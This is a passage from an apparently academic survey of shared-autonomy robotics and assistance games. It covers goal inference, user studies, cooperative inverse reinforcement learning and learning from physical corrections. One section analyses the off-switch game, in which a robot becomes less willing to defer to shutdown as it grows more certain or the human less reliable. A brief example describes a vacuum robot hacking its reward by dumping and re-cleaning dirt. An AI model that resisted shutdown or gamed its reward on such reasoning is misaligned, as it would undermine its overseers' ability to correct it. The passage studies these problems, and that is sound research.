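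The likelihood of an input comes from the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues. A sequence $\xi$ of positions and inputs has probability $p(\xi \mid g) \propto \exp(-C_g(\xi))$, where $C_g$ is its total cost for someone with goal $g$. For a single input this becomes

$$\pi(u \mid x, g) = \exp\big(V_g(x) - Q_g(x,u)\big), \qquad V_g(x) = -\log \int \exp\big(-Q_g(x,u')\big)\,du'$$

$Q_g(x,u)$ is the cost of making the push $u$ and then carrying on in the same roughly efficient way, and $V_g$ summarises the costs of all the pushes the user could have made. An efficient push has a low $Q_g$ and therefore a high probability. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with costs in place of rewards. In practice the group computed this probability with Dragan and Srinivasa's approximation, so the two systems differ mainly in how they use their guess of the goal.

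The guessing differs in one important way. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula uses only the movement's starting point and current position. That was reasonable in their study, because the camera recorded the user's own arm. With a joystick, the current position depends partly on the robot's own movements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both objects cost 5 to reach from the starting position, and that the robot then moves by itself, with nobody touching the joystick, to a point from which the cup costs 4 and the canteen 6. The formula multiplies the cup's probability by $\exp(5-4)$ and the canteen's by $\exp(5-6)$, which raises the cup from 0.5 to 0.88, as much as two deliberate pushes to the left did in the running example.

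To prevent this, Javdani's group multiply only the probabilities of the user's inputs, each judged from the position where the user made it:

$$p(\xi \mid g) = \prod_t \pi(u_t \mid x_t, g)$$

If the user does nothing, the arm may still move, but the belief stays where it was.

### The cup and the canteen

To choose a motion, the robot uses the QMDP approximation, the same average over goals that Fern's assistant used:

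$$Q(b, a, u) = \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x, a, u)$$

This $Q_g$ is the cost-to-go of the robot's motion $a$ when the goal is $g$ and the user is giving input $u$, so the robot picks the motion with the lowest value. Suppose that moving left costs 4 in total if the user wants the cup and 9 if the user wants the canteen. Moving right costs 9 and 4. Moving forward costs 5 either way, since it brings the hand closer to both objects. The expected costs are then:

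| Probability of the cup | Left | Forward | Right | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no input yet) | 6.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | forward |
| 0.73 (one push left) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 7.6 | forward |
| 0.88 (two pushes left) | 4.6 | 5.0 | 8.4 | left |

The robot starts moving before the user has pushed. After one push, it estimates that the cup is nearly three times as likely as the canteen to be the goal, but it still goes forward because a wrong turn would be worse than a short delay. After the second push, it turns left. The switch comes when the cup's probability is 0.8, where $4b + 9(1-b) = 5$. This threshold depends on where the objects are and is not set by hand. A third push, to the right, would bring the cup's probability back below 0.8, and the robot would go forward again.

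If no forward motion were useful, for instance because the hand was already directly between the two objects, the robot could not help with both at once. Assistance then grows with confidence in one goal, which Javdani and his co-authors note can be read as a form of blending. Their method helps most when the possible goals share part of the route.

Like Fern's assistant, this robot never chooses a less helpful action in order to learn the user's goal. A robot that did might move the hand to a place where users with different goals would push in very different directions, even if this made the trip longer. Javdani's group consider it an advantage in shared control that their robot doesn't do this, and cite earlier work suggesting that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers.

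The experiments also simplified how $Q_g$ is computed. A full QMDP planner would predict what the user will do at every later step, but the robot planned as if the user would stop giving input and it would finish the task alone. This made the calculation fast enough to run 50 times a second in the later experiments and protected the plan from errors in the user model. It also matters for the comparison with assistance games, because the user's input serves only as evidence about the goal. The plan includes no future human actions, and therefore no human responses to what the robot does.

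### Faster help that people did not prefer

Javdani's group compared their planner with predict-then-blend in a study with ten participants, all with robotics experience. Each participant used both methods to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, and half used the planner first. Both methods used the same goal predictor, and blending used the distance-based confidence described above. With the planner, participants finished significantly faster ($F(1,9) = 12.98$, $p = 0.006$) and moved the joysticks significantly less ($F(1,9) = 7.76$, $p = 0.021$).

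The researchers had expected people to also prefer the planner. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the planner), with 4 as neutral, the average was 2.90. Asked how much they would like to use each method, participants gave blending 4.90 out of 7 and the planner 4.10. With ten participants, neither difference was statistically significant, so the results did not show a preference for either method, even though the planner was faster. However, in the journal version's analysis, participants felt significantly more in control with blending ($p = 0.007$). One participant acknowledged being a little faster with the planner but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

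The recordings show that people used the planner in very different ways. One participant who liked it let the robot do most of the reaching and never pushed forward, because the arm was going that way anyway. Others, who preferred blending, often pushed against the robot. The model assumes that users steer as if there were no assistance, but all of these participants were responding to it, so Javdani and his co-authors hoped to extend the model to a stochastic game.

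The journal version adds a harder and more realistic task. Javdani and colleagues asked 23 able-bodied people to spear one of three bites of food with a fork held by a Kinova Mico, a commercial assistive arm, and analysed data from 22 of them. The joystick controlled two directions of motion at a time, so participants had to press a button to switch between moving and rotating the fork. They tried four methods five times each: direct control, blending, the planner, and a fully autonomous robot that chose which bite to spear.

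With blending, the robot gave no help 69 percent of the time because its confidence in the goal was too low. It took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence threshold, while the whole task took 18.5 seconds on average with the planner. The difficult part was turning the fork to point down at the start. The planner could help with that because every bite required it, but one participant said that under blending "most of the hard work was done by me". Blending was not significantly better than direct control in success rate, time or number of mode switches. The planner was faster than both ($p < 0.001$) and more successful, though the difference in success between the planner and blending was only just significant ($p = 0.0498$).

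This time people preferred the planner to blending, both when they rated how much they would like to use each method ($p = 0.012$) and when they ranked all four ($p = 0.006$). They preferred it even though they again felt less in control with it. Participants felt less in control with each step towards more automation, and all the differences were significant. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but on average participants ranked it below direct control, though this difference was not significant. Several people objected that they could not choose their food.

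In a third study the robot had its own job. A person tied ribbons around four boxes while a two-armed robot called HERB stamped them, and the two could not work on the same box at once. The equations stay almost the same, except that the robot's cost now favours any box the person is not about to use. The researchers recruited 28 people and excluded two from all analyses. They compared the planner with a fixed order of boxes and with a predict-then-act method that committed to a box once its prediction of the person's choice reached 50 percent:

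| | Fixed order | Predict, then act | Planner over all goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until both had finished | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
| Time for the robot's own work | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |

The planner was significantly slower overall than either alternative, because it kept revising the robot's motion and used a less optimised motion planner. But the robot's hand never came within 8 centimetres of a participant's, the distance the researchers counted as a collision, whereas the predict-then-act method spent 0.44 percent of the trial that close. With the planner, people also waited 0.46 seconds, compared with 1.62 for the fixed order. People's ratings of the robot did not depend on the method once the analysis took collisions into account.

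These studies are strong evidence that planning under uncertainty about a person's goal worked on physical robots without an assistance game. The speed advantage is less general than the first study suggested, since it appeared when the robot and the person shared control of one arm but not when they worked side by side.

### How much control people want

A planner that minimises time to the goal can identify the goal correctly and still do something the person dislikes. The issue is what researchers call control authority, the extent to which the user determines the robot's motion. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance And Satisfaction* (2012), by Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, reports a study of control authority with people who might need such a robot. Dragan and Srinivasa cite it, as does Javdani's group.

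In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, ten people with spinal cord injuries practised picking up and placing objects with a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm over three weeks, controlling it either manually or in a supervised autonomous mode. According to Dragan and Srinivasa's summary, users preferred the manual mode. But Javdani and colleagues note that completion times in the two modes were indistinguishable, so these users did not have to give up speed to keep control. The study is evidence that people value control for its own sake, but it provides little evidence of how much they would give up for it.

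In 2011, You and Hauser found the opposite preference. In a complex simulated task, their users preferred to click on a goal and let the robot do everything else. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that task difficulty explains the conflict. In their own study, users preferred aggressive help on hard tasks when the robot had the right goal, but were split on easy ones, where some chose timid help because they felt more in control, even though it took slightly longer. The results for grasping and feeding fit this pattern, but Javdani's group doubt that difficulty is the whole explanation. Blending began to help in time to rotate the hand in the grasping task, but in the feeding task its help came after the rotation that people found most tedious.

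Defenders of the planning approach can reply that a liking for control is just another cost. Javdani's 2015 model already includes one. Write $\mathcal{D}(u)$ for the motion that the joystick input $u$ would produce without assistance. The robot's cost is then the user's cost for reaching the goal plus a penalty for departing from the command:

$$C^{\text{rob}} = C^{\text{usr}} + \big(a - \mathcal{D}(u)\big)^2$$

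A little algebra shows what the penalty does. For small motions, the expected cost-to-go changes roughly in a straight line, with some slope $q$. If the designer multiplies the penalty by a weight $\lambda$, the robot minimises $q\,a + \lambda\,(a - \mathcal{D}(u))^2$, and the best motion is

$$a = \mathcal{D}(u) - \frac{q}{2\lambda}$$

The robot adds a push towards lower expected cost to the user's full command, and the arm moves according to the sum. Javdani's version has $\lambda = 1$, and the journal version derives the same sum for that case. Suppose that, with $\lambda = 1$, the user pushes right at speed 1 and the robot, which favours the cup, adds 0.6 to the left, so the arm moves right at 0.4. With $\lambda = 3$, the robot adds only 0.2 and the arm moves right at 0.8. A very large $\lambda$ gives the user direct control.

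The formula also shows that the planner is closer to blending in practice than the theory suggests. It still adds two commands together, and its cost function in these experiments was a simple function of distance with no term for obstacles, so it could also hit the vase in Trautman's example.

So the model can represent a wish for control, but the penalty was not enough to satisfy it. The participants who felt less in control in 2015 were using a robot that already had this term. Perhaps the penalty was weighted too low for them, or it measures the wrong thing. Participants' answers differed less between the two methods on whether the robot did what they wanted than on whether they felt in control, so some apparently got the motion they wanted but still missed steering it. Others complained of unexpected movements, which likely included the arm starting to move while the joystick was at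 rest. Javdani and his co-authors conclude that the cost function should change to avoid whatever dissatisfies people, and that robots should learn it separately for each user.

In these systems, the robot is uncertain only about which object, bite or box the person has in mind. The designer decides in advance how much the person cares about speed, effort and control, and the robot treats that decision as correct. The researchers learned from a questionnaire that some users of Javdani's robot would rather be slower, which the robot could not have inferred from their joystick input.

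## What cooperative inverse reinforcement learning added

In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the kind of game that Javdani and colleagues had hoped to build, and called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The best argument that CIRL was new is that the person's behaviour is part of the game's solution, whereas in the earlier models the designer supplies it.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors wanted to formally define value alignment, the problem of making a machine pursue what people actually want, rather than to improve joystick control. They find two flaws in using IRL for this, by having a robot watch people, infer their reward function and adopt it. The first is that a robot that watches people get their morning coffee would learn to want coffee for itself, which is easy to fix by rewarding the robot when the person gets coffee. The second is harder to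 fix: IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if no robot were there. Someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee would do better to explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is, and let it try, but standard IRL doesn't allow for this kind of teaching.

### The game and its predecessors

An assistance game consists of

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

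$S$ is the set of world states, $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot, and $T$ gives the chance of each next state after a pair of actions. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward, the same number for both players. Each round starts with a random draw of a state and a $\theta$ from the distribution $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees $\theta$. At every step both see the state, choose their actions and observe each other's choice. The solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward:

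$$\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

The reward contains no term for teaching or learning. The human has a reason to inform the robot only because a better-informed robot obtains more reward for both of them, an incentive that *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) describes as indirect. Researchers on optimal teaching had already studied how to choose examples for a learner, but their objective was fast learning. In the game, information is valuable only to the extent that it increases the reward, so the model also determines when teaching is not worthwhile. Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 idea of intent-expressive inputs included no such calculation.

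The three models have most of their parts in common:

| | Hidden-goal MDP | Shared-autonomy POMDP | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What both sides see | the world state | the robot's position | the world state |
| What only the person knows | a goal from a finite list | a goal from a finite list | reward parameters $\theta$, possibly continuous |
| What the person does | takes actions | gives inputs, which the model treats as observations | takes actions |
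| What the helper does | takes actions, including none | moves the robot | takes actions |
| Payoff | reward from the person's point of view | the user's cost plus a penalty for departing from the command | one reward for both players |
| **The person's policy** | **given; it can be any policy** | **given; roughly efficient, as if without help** | **solved for, together with the robot's** |
| Solution | a policy for the assistant | a policy for the robot | a pair of policies |

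The row in bold shows the main difference. In the example of the cup and the canteen, the designer had to supply the probability that the user pushes left, which was 0.8 for a user who wants the cup and 0.3 for one who wants the canteen. In an assistance game, the solver looks for the probabilities that serve the user best.

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors write that the hidden-goal MDP "can be considered a special case of CIRL", in which $\theta$ stands for a goal. They stress that Fern's group made the person part of the environment. Treating the person as a decision-maker instead is, they write, "crucial to modeling the human's incentive to *teach*".

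Calling Fern's hidden-goal MDP a "special case" of the game is slightly imprecise, because the MDP includes a policy for the person, possibly a bad one, and the game's definition does not. More exactly, Fern's problem is the one the robot faces once someone has fixed the human's policy in the game. The game therefore allows more general questions about the person, but the older model can describe people who behave in ways that no optimal player would.

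A cooking task in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows when the robot's problem stops being an ordinary POMDP. At each step, a person and a robot each prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or nothing. A sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, while tomato soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. If the person considers only the recipe and what is already prepared, the robot faces an ordinary POMDP. This changes if she also considers what the robot will infer from her actions. If she wants soup, she should start with tomatoes, which only the soup needs. If the robot expects that, she can signal a sandwich by starting with bread, even though both recipes contain it. Her best choice now depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's interpretation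 depends on what she would have chosen for each recipe, so a designer cannot specify her policy first and then plan the robot's response.

### A coordinator who does not know the goal

Games in which the players know different things are usually much harder to solve than problems with one decision-maker. The general model for a team is the decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in which agents share a reward but each acts on its own observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that with two or more agents these problems are complete for nondeterministic exponential time, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2000. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve them all, and in the worst case any algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time. Exact algorithms for ordinary POMDPs need only exponential time. For comparison,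 $2^5$ is 32, while $2^{2^5}$ is more than four billion.

An assistance game is an unusually simple Dec-POMDP, because only one player has private information and that information never changes. Hadfield-Menell's group exploit this with a construction from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012). The construction introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only the information that all the players share. Because the right action may depend on private information, the coordinator gives each player a rule, or "prescription", instead of a single action. The rule assigns an action to every piece of private information the player might have.

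Nayyar and his co-authors use an example with two controllers to show how the coordinator reduces the search. Each controller sees a shared signal and a private signal, each either 0 or 1, and then chooses between two actions. A controller has $2^4 = 16$ possible strategies, so there are 256 pairs to search. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared signal separately. For each value, each controller has four possible rules for choosing an action from its private signal, which gives 16 pairs per value and 32 in all.

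At the table with the cup and the canteen, the coordinator sees the arm and every push of the joystick but doesn't know which object the user wants. It could tell the user to "push left if you want the cup and right if you want the canteen" and tell the robot to move forward. If the user then pushes left, its belief that the user wants the cup goes from 0.5 to 1. If it had instead told the user to "push left in either case", the same push would leave the belief at 0.5. The coordinator's choice of instruction therefore determines what the push will reveal as well as where the arm will move.

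This turns the game into a POMDP with one decision-maker. The only thing hidden from the coordinator is $\theta$, so the number of states is

$$|S_C| = |S| \cdot |\Theta|$$

With 100 arm positions and two objects, there are 200 states, the same number as if the designer had fixed the user's policy. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state would also have to include everything each agent has privately observed. With two possible private observations per step, one agent alone could have 1,024 histories after ten steps and over a million after twenty.

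The reduction also explains why the robot needs to remember nothing except its belief. The optimal policy in any POMDP depends only on the current belief, and the coordinator's belief consists of the visible state and a probability distribution over $\theta$. The robot sees everything that the coordinator sees, so it can compute the same distribution. So can the human, who knows $\theta$ as well. Some optimal pair of policies therefore has the form

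$$a^R = \pi^R(s, b), \qquad a^H = \pi^H(s, b, \theta)$$

The robot's policy has the same form as in shared autonomy, but the human's policy now also depends on $b$, the robot's current belief. She might therefore push hard to the left while the robot is uncertain and relax once it has inferred what she wants.

The coordinator has a small number of states but a very large number of possible instructions. Each instruction must specify an action for every $\theta$, so Malik and colleagues count $|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$ choices at every step. In the cooking task, with four options for each player and two recipes, that is $4^2 \times 4 = 64$. With six recipes it would be 16,384. They later removed the exponential factor by working out the human's best action inside the planning step, which leaves only the robot's actions to search. Hadfield-Menell's group had acknowledged in 2016 that the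 reduced problem could still be very challenging, but they had established that it is much easier than a Dec-POMDP and that approximate methods can safely ignore everything but the state and the belief.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-phase game to find out whether a person should ever behave differently because a robot is learning from her. The human acts while the robot watches in the learning phase, and then the robot acts alone in the deployment phase. The game models apprenticeship learning, in which a robot learns a task from demonstrations.

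In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. The hidden parameter $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is the value of a paperclip, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ equally likely.

A person who ignores the robot makes whichever option is worth most on its own, which is two staples if $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. She makes one of each only at exactly 0.5, where all three options are worth the same. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors call this behaviour "demonstration by expert", and IRL algorithms assume it.

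The robot's best response to such an expert is to run IRL and then act on the average $\theta$ in its belief. If it sees two staples, it infers that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It then expects 90 staples to be worth $90 \times 0.75 = 67.5$, compared with 50 for the mixed batch, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it infers that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, compared with 45 for 90 of either item.

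Now suppose the human knows that the robot reasons like this. If she makes two staples, she earns $2(1-\theta)$ and the robot adds $90(1-\theta)$, which comes to $92(1-\theta)$. If she makes one of each, she earns 1 and the robot adds 50, for a total of 51. One of each is better when

$$51 > 92(1-\theta), \quad \text{that is, when } \theta > \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446$$

By symmetry, one of each beats two paperclips when $\theta$ is below 51/92, or about 0.554. Here are the totals for a human who slightly prefers staples, with $\theta = 0.49$:

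| The human makes | Worth now | The robot then makes | Worth later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

She gives up 0.02 at first by making one of each, but ends up 4.08 ahead. An expert acting alone would have made two staples, and the robot would have mistaken a slight preference for a strong one.

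This proves that acting as a lone expert is not always the best response to a robot that learns by IRL. Write $\pi^E$ for the expert's policy and $\mathbf{br}$ for "best response to". Then there are games in which

$$\mathbf{br}(\mathbf{br}(\pi^E)) \neq \pi^E$$

IRL is the robot's best response to a human who demonstrates a task as an expert would perform it. Once the robot uses IRL, however, the human's best response is to demonstrate differently, so a designer who chooses IRL because users demonstrate efficiently gives them a reason to stop doing so. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors conclude that we should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn. That is a prediction about real people and needs its own evidence.

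The theorem shows only that such games exist, and the effect in this one is small. The human departs from the expert's choice for about 11 percent of the possible values of $\theta$. Averaged over all values, the total rises from 69 to about 69.3. The robot's behaviour doesn't change. It still responds to two staples with 90 staples, and to one of each with 50 of each, so the code written for the expert would work equally well for the teacher.

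A conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether the result depends on the human and the robot having different abilities. In this example it does. If the human could also choose between 90 of one item and 50 of each, she would make the mixed batch exactly when the robot should, and the robot could copy her. The paper's experiment shows that the effect can also occur without different abilities.

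### A simulated teacher on a grid

In the experiment, the human moves around a two-dimensional grid while the robot watches, and then the robot collects reward by itself. Both can make the same moves, but the human starts in the middle of the map and the robot starts at a random place. An expert human heads for the square with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns where the best square is but little about the rest of the map. A robot that starts far from that square might do better at a smaller peak nearby, if it knew about it.

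The reward of each square is a weighted sum of features, $\phi(s)^\top\theta$, where each feature measures closeness to some point on the map. Computing the perfect demonstration would be too slow, so the simulated teacher uses a shortcut. For her true $\theta$, she works out $\phi_\theta$, the total of each feature that the robot would expect to see from someone with those preferences. She then picks the path $\tau$ that maximises

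$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward collected along the way. The second is a penalty for showing the robot a misleading mixture of features, and $\eta$ sets how much reward the teacher will give up to avoid that. In the example from Hadfield-Menell's group, the teacher visits both areas of high reward instead of settling in the better one, and the robot infers a much more accurate map of the reward.

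The researchers compared the teacher with the expert on 500 randomly drawn sets of reward parameters, with either 3 or 10 features. The robot always learned by maximum-entropy IRL. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate of $\theta$ instead of the truth. They also measured how far the estimated rewards were from the true ones, and how much the behaviour predicted from the estimate differed from that predicted from the truth. The teacher's demonstrations did better on all three measures ($F > 962$, $p < 0.0001$ in every case). On the two secondary measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, which they take to mean that fewer preferences are easier to teach.

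*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also varied how rational the robot assumes the human to be, a setting that works like $\beta$ in the Boltzmann formula. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any demonstration. If it expects perfection, many different reward functions predict exactly the same path, and the teacher has no way to show it which one is hers.

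No people took part. The "human" was a program that had access to the robot's learning algorithm and chose its path accordingly, so the result is about what a well-informed teacher could achieve. The very small p-values mean that the advantage was consistent across simulated reward functions, but they don't show whether a person could find such a path or would want to. One reviewer asked whether the expert did badly only because the robot saw a single demonstration. The doubt is fair, since several expert demonstrations from different starting points might also have revealed the smaller peaks.

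The four reviewers disagreed about how much was new. One praised a "novel model" whose value would depend on how realistic it was, and another called the novelty doubtful. Two found the theory straightforward or not very deep, and one wanted results from real data. Their complaints about the mathematics are partly fair, because the reduction came from Nayyar's group and the robot in the experiment ran an algorithm from 2008. The paper's new contribution was to pose the problem so that a person's teaching follows from what she wants.

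### When the robot has to change too

In both the office-supplies example and the grid experiment, only the human behaves differently. The case for the game would be stronger if a robot designed for it acted differently from an IRL robot that saw the same thing. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example of this from a block-building task. Their definition of the game is essentially the same, except that the human moves first in each step.

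A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible target needs a block on top and a block at the side, in either order. Call it the tall shape. The other target, the low shape, needs the next block to go at the side. Suppose the person wants the low shape but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. She puts a block at the side. A perfectly rational person working alone would always do this for the low shape, and half the time for the tall one, so an IRL robot computes

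$$b_{\text{new}}(\text{low}) = \frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.33$$

The robot still considers the tall shape more likely and puts its block on top, which completes the wrong structure. If she had put her block on top instead, the robot would have added one at the side, with the same result, so no move gets her what she wants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling and prove that assuming a more rational human can't overcome it. In this task, the person can't get the low shape whenever the robot's initial probability for it is below one third.

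In their solution to the game, the person is pedagogic, meaning she chooses her actions partly to inform the robot. If she wanted the tall shape, she would put her block on top, because that move could only mean the tall shape. The robot is pragmatic, meaning it assumes she chooses her actions to inform it. It therefore takes a block at the side as a sure sign of the low shape and builds that, even though it started out at 0.2.

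The robot acts differently even though its prior and observation are the same. A hidden-goal planner could match this behavior if the designer entered the pedagogic policy as the user model. But the designer would first have to work out that policy, which depends on how the robot interprets the blocks, and doing so means solving the assistance game.

### Nobody can program the person

The pragmatic robot's confidence is justified only if the person puts the block on top when she wants the tall shape. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this weakness in their own construction, where the coordinator gives each player a rule. They write that programming both to follow a set policy is "clearly infeasible in reality". An optimal pair of policies is the best that the two could do if they agreed on everything before the human learned $\theta$, but real users and robots rarely get the chance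 to agree in advance.

Even two perfectly rational players could fail if they haven't agreed on a joint policy. Suppose that tapping either of two joystick buttons carries no penalty and moves nothing. Using the first button for the cup and the second for the canteen is then an optimal convention, and so is the reverse. If the user adopts one and the robot the other, the robot will confidently fetch the wrong object every time, and ignoring the buttons would have been safer. Hadfield-Menell's group left this coordination problem to future work, along with the question of how two independent actors come to play best responses to each other. They did see a more modest use for the joint policy in helping to train people to be better teachers.

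## From guessing the goal to learning the objective

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) points out that in shared autonomy, the user's goal is the only part of the objective that the robot doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the robot to learn the rest too. At the end of their 2016 paper on assistance games, they advise designers against giving a machine any particular purpose in advance, and would rather have machines that are guaranteed to learn the right one over time. They worry that people state objectives badly. For example, if a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up.

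Their advice can't be followed literally, because the robot in an assistance game still has a fixed aim, to maximise the person's reward, and a designer still chooses the possible values of $\theta$. But the advice does describe a different research problem from reducing how much a user has to steer. The view that the game changed aims more than techniques depends on whether researchers took up that problem, and it could be right even if they solved it with old mathematics.

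### Why a robot would let someone switch it off

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, derive a reason to accept correction from uncertainty about reward. A robot is considering an action whose value to the person, $U$, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or presses the off switch. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the robot gives a probability of 0.6 to $U = 10$ and 0.4 to $U = -10$. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A rational person would stop the action exactly when it is harmful, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. In general the gain from waiting for a rational person is

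$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

which is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the person less reliable. In the example, waiting beats acting only if the person makes the wrong call less than 40 percent of the time, which is the robot's probability that the action is harmful. A robot that was 95 percent sure of the action would wait only for someone who erred less than 5 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors describe an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. Designers cannot fix the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, especially when it has many actions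 to choose from.

Here the assistance game does supply the model, as the paper states, but the calculation doesn't need the part of the game that was new. Hadfield-Menell's group specify how the person decides, either perfectly or with Boltzmann errors, and then compute what the robot should do. They warn that the result disappears if the human is an ordinary part of the environment, meaning that the human's choice is random and unrelated to $U$. In Fern's hidden-goal MDP, however, the user's policy depends on the goal. If the action were good under one goal and bad under the other, and the assistant had the option of waiting, Fern's planner would compute the same 6 and 2. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the resemblance easier to see, since Nature first draws the value of the action, which only the person knows. A round of the doorman task also starts with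 a random goal. Fern's group could have asked in 2007 whether a machine would accept a veto, but they had little reason to, because their assistant opened doors and suggested folders.

### A push on the arm as evidence

People can also correct a robot arm by pushing it, which is milder than switching it off. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) describes an arm that carries a mug from a cabinet to a table, higher than its owner likes, so she pushes the arm down. Under impedance control, a standard method, the arm yields like a spring and returns to its old path as soon as she lets go, so she has to keep pushing.

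Bajcsy and her co-authors treat the push as evidence about the reward:

$$r = \theta^\top \phi(x, u_R, u_H) - \lambda \lVert u_H \rVert^2$$

The features $\phi$ are quantities the designer chose to measure, such as the mug's distance from the table. The robot doesn't know their weights $\theta$. The last term penalizes the person's effort $u_H$. The probability of a push rises exponentially with its value, as in the Boltzmann formula, so this is a POMDP with $\theta$ in place of the goal.

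Solving it exactly would take far too long while the arm is moving. Bajcsy's group therefore use the QMDP approximation, citing Javdani's work, and then simplify further by replacing the belief with a single best estimate $\hat\theta$. They also turn each push into a whole path. If $\xi_R$ is the path the robot had planned, they bend it smoothly in the direction of the push to get $\xi_H$, the path the person seems to want. Writing $\Phi$ for the feature totals along a path, the new estimate after one push maximises

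$$\theta^\top\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2$$

This is the advantage of the person's path over the robot's, minus a penalty for moving far from the current weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

Suppose the two features are closeness to the table and distance from the person, with invented totals of 3 and 6 for the planned path and 5 and 5 for the bent one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight on closeness to the table rises by 0.2 and the weight on distance from the person falls by 0.1. The robot plans again with the new weights, and the mug stays low after she lets go. Because the robot has learned a reward, not just a path, it would also keep the mug low over a second table.

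The fall of 0.1 is an accident. She wanted the mug lower, not closer to her, but it is hard to push an arm with seven joints so that only one feature changes. Losey and colleagues therefore add a version that updates only the weight of the feature that best matches the push.

Ten people with technical backgrounds tried the original method on a Kinova arm. Their three tasks were to make the arm keep a cup upright, carry it closer to the table, and keep it away from a laptop. They did each task both with learning and with impedance control alone. With learning, they used less force ($F(1,116) = 86.29$), spent less time pushing ($F(1,116) = 75.52$) and got better paths ($F(1,116) = 21.85$), all with $p < 0.0001$. They also rated whether the robot understood how they wanted the task done, and the average on a seven-point scale was 5.10 with learning and 1.70 without. They didn't find the learning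 robot any easier to anticipate.

The size of these effects is unsurprising, since the other robot couldn't learn at all. The experimenters also decided what the right behaviour was, showed it to the participants, and gave the robot the relevant feature in advance. So the study is good evidence that people can convey a weight by pushing, but it doesn't test whether a robot can discover a preference its designer hadn't thought of.

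Bajcsy and colleagues do not cite the assistance game as a model or a motivation. They say they did the work because people shouldn't have to keep correcting a robot for the same mistake. Dragan was an author of both papers, so the assistance game may well have had some influence, but the work they cite on shared autonomy and IRL is enough to account for the method.

Their simplifications also remove the uncertainty that the off-switch argument depends on. The robot keeps a single estimate of the weights instead of a probability distribution over them, so it always acts as if that estimate were right. It yields to a push because its controller is springy, not because it has calculated that the person may know better. In 2018 Losey and O'Malley restored some of the uncertainty with a filter that tracks how sure the robot is of each weight and a planner that avoids relying on features the robot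 is unsure about.

### When no known objective explains the push

Suppose the person pushes the arm because she wants it further from her body, and the robot has no feature for that. If her push also happens to lower the arm, the update rule will increase the weight on closeness to the table, and the arm will sink. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that keeping a full belief would not prevent this, because the robot would still compare its objectives with one another without checking whether any of them is correct.

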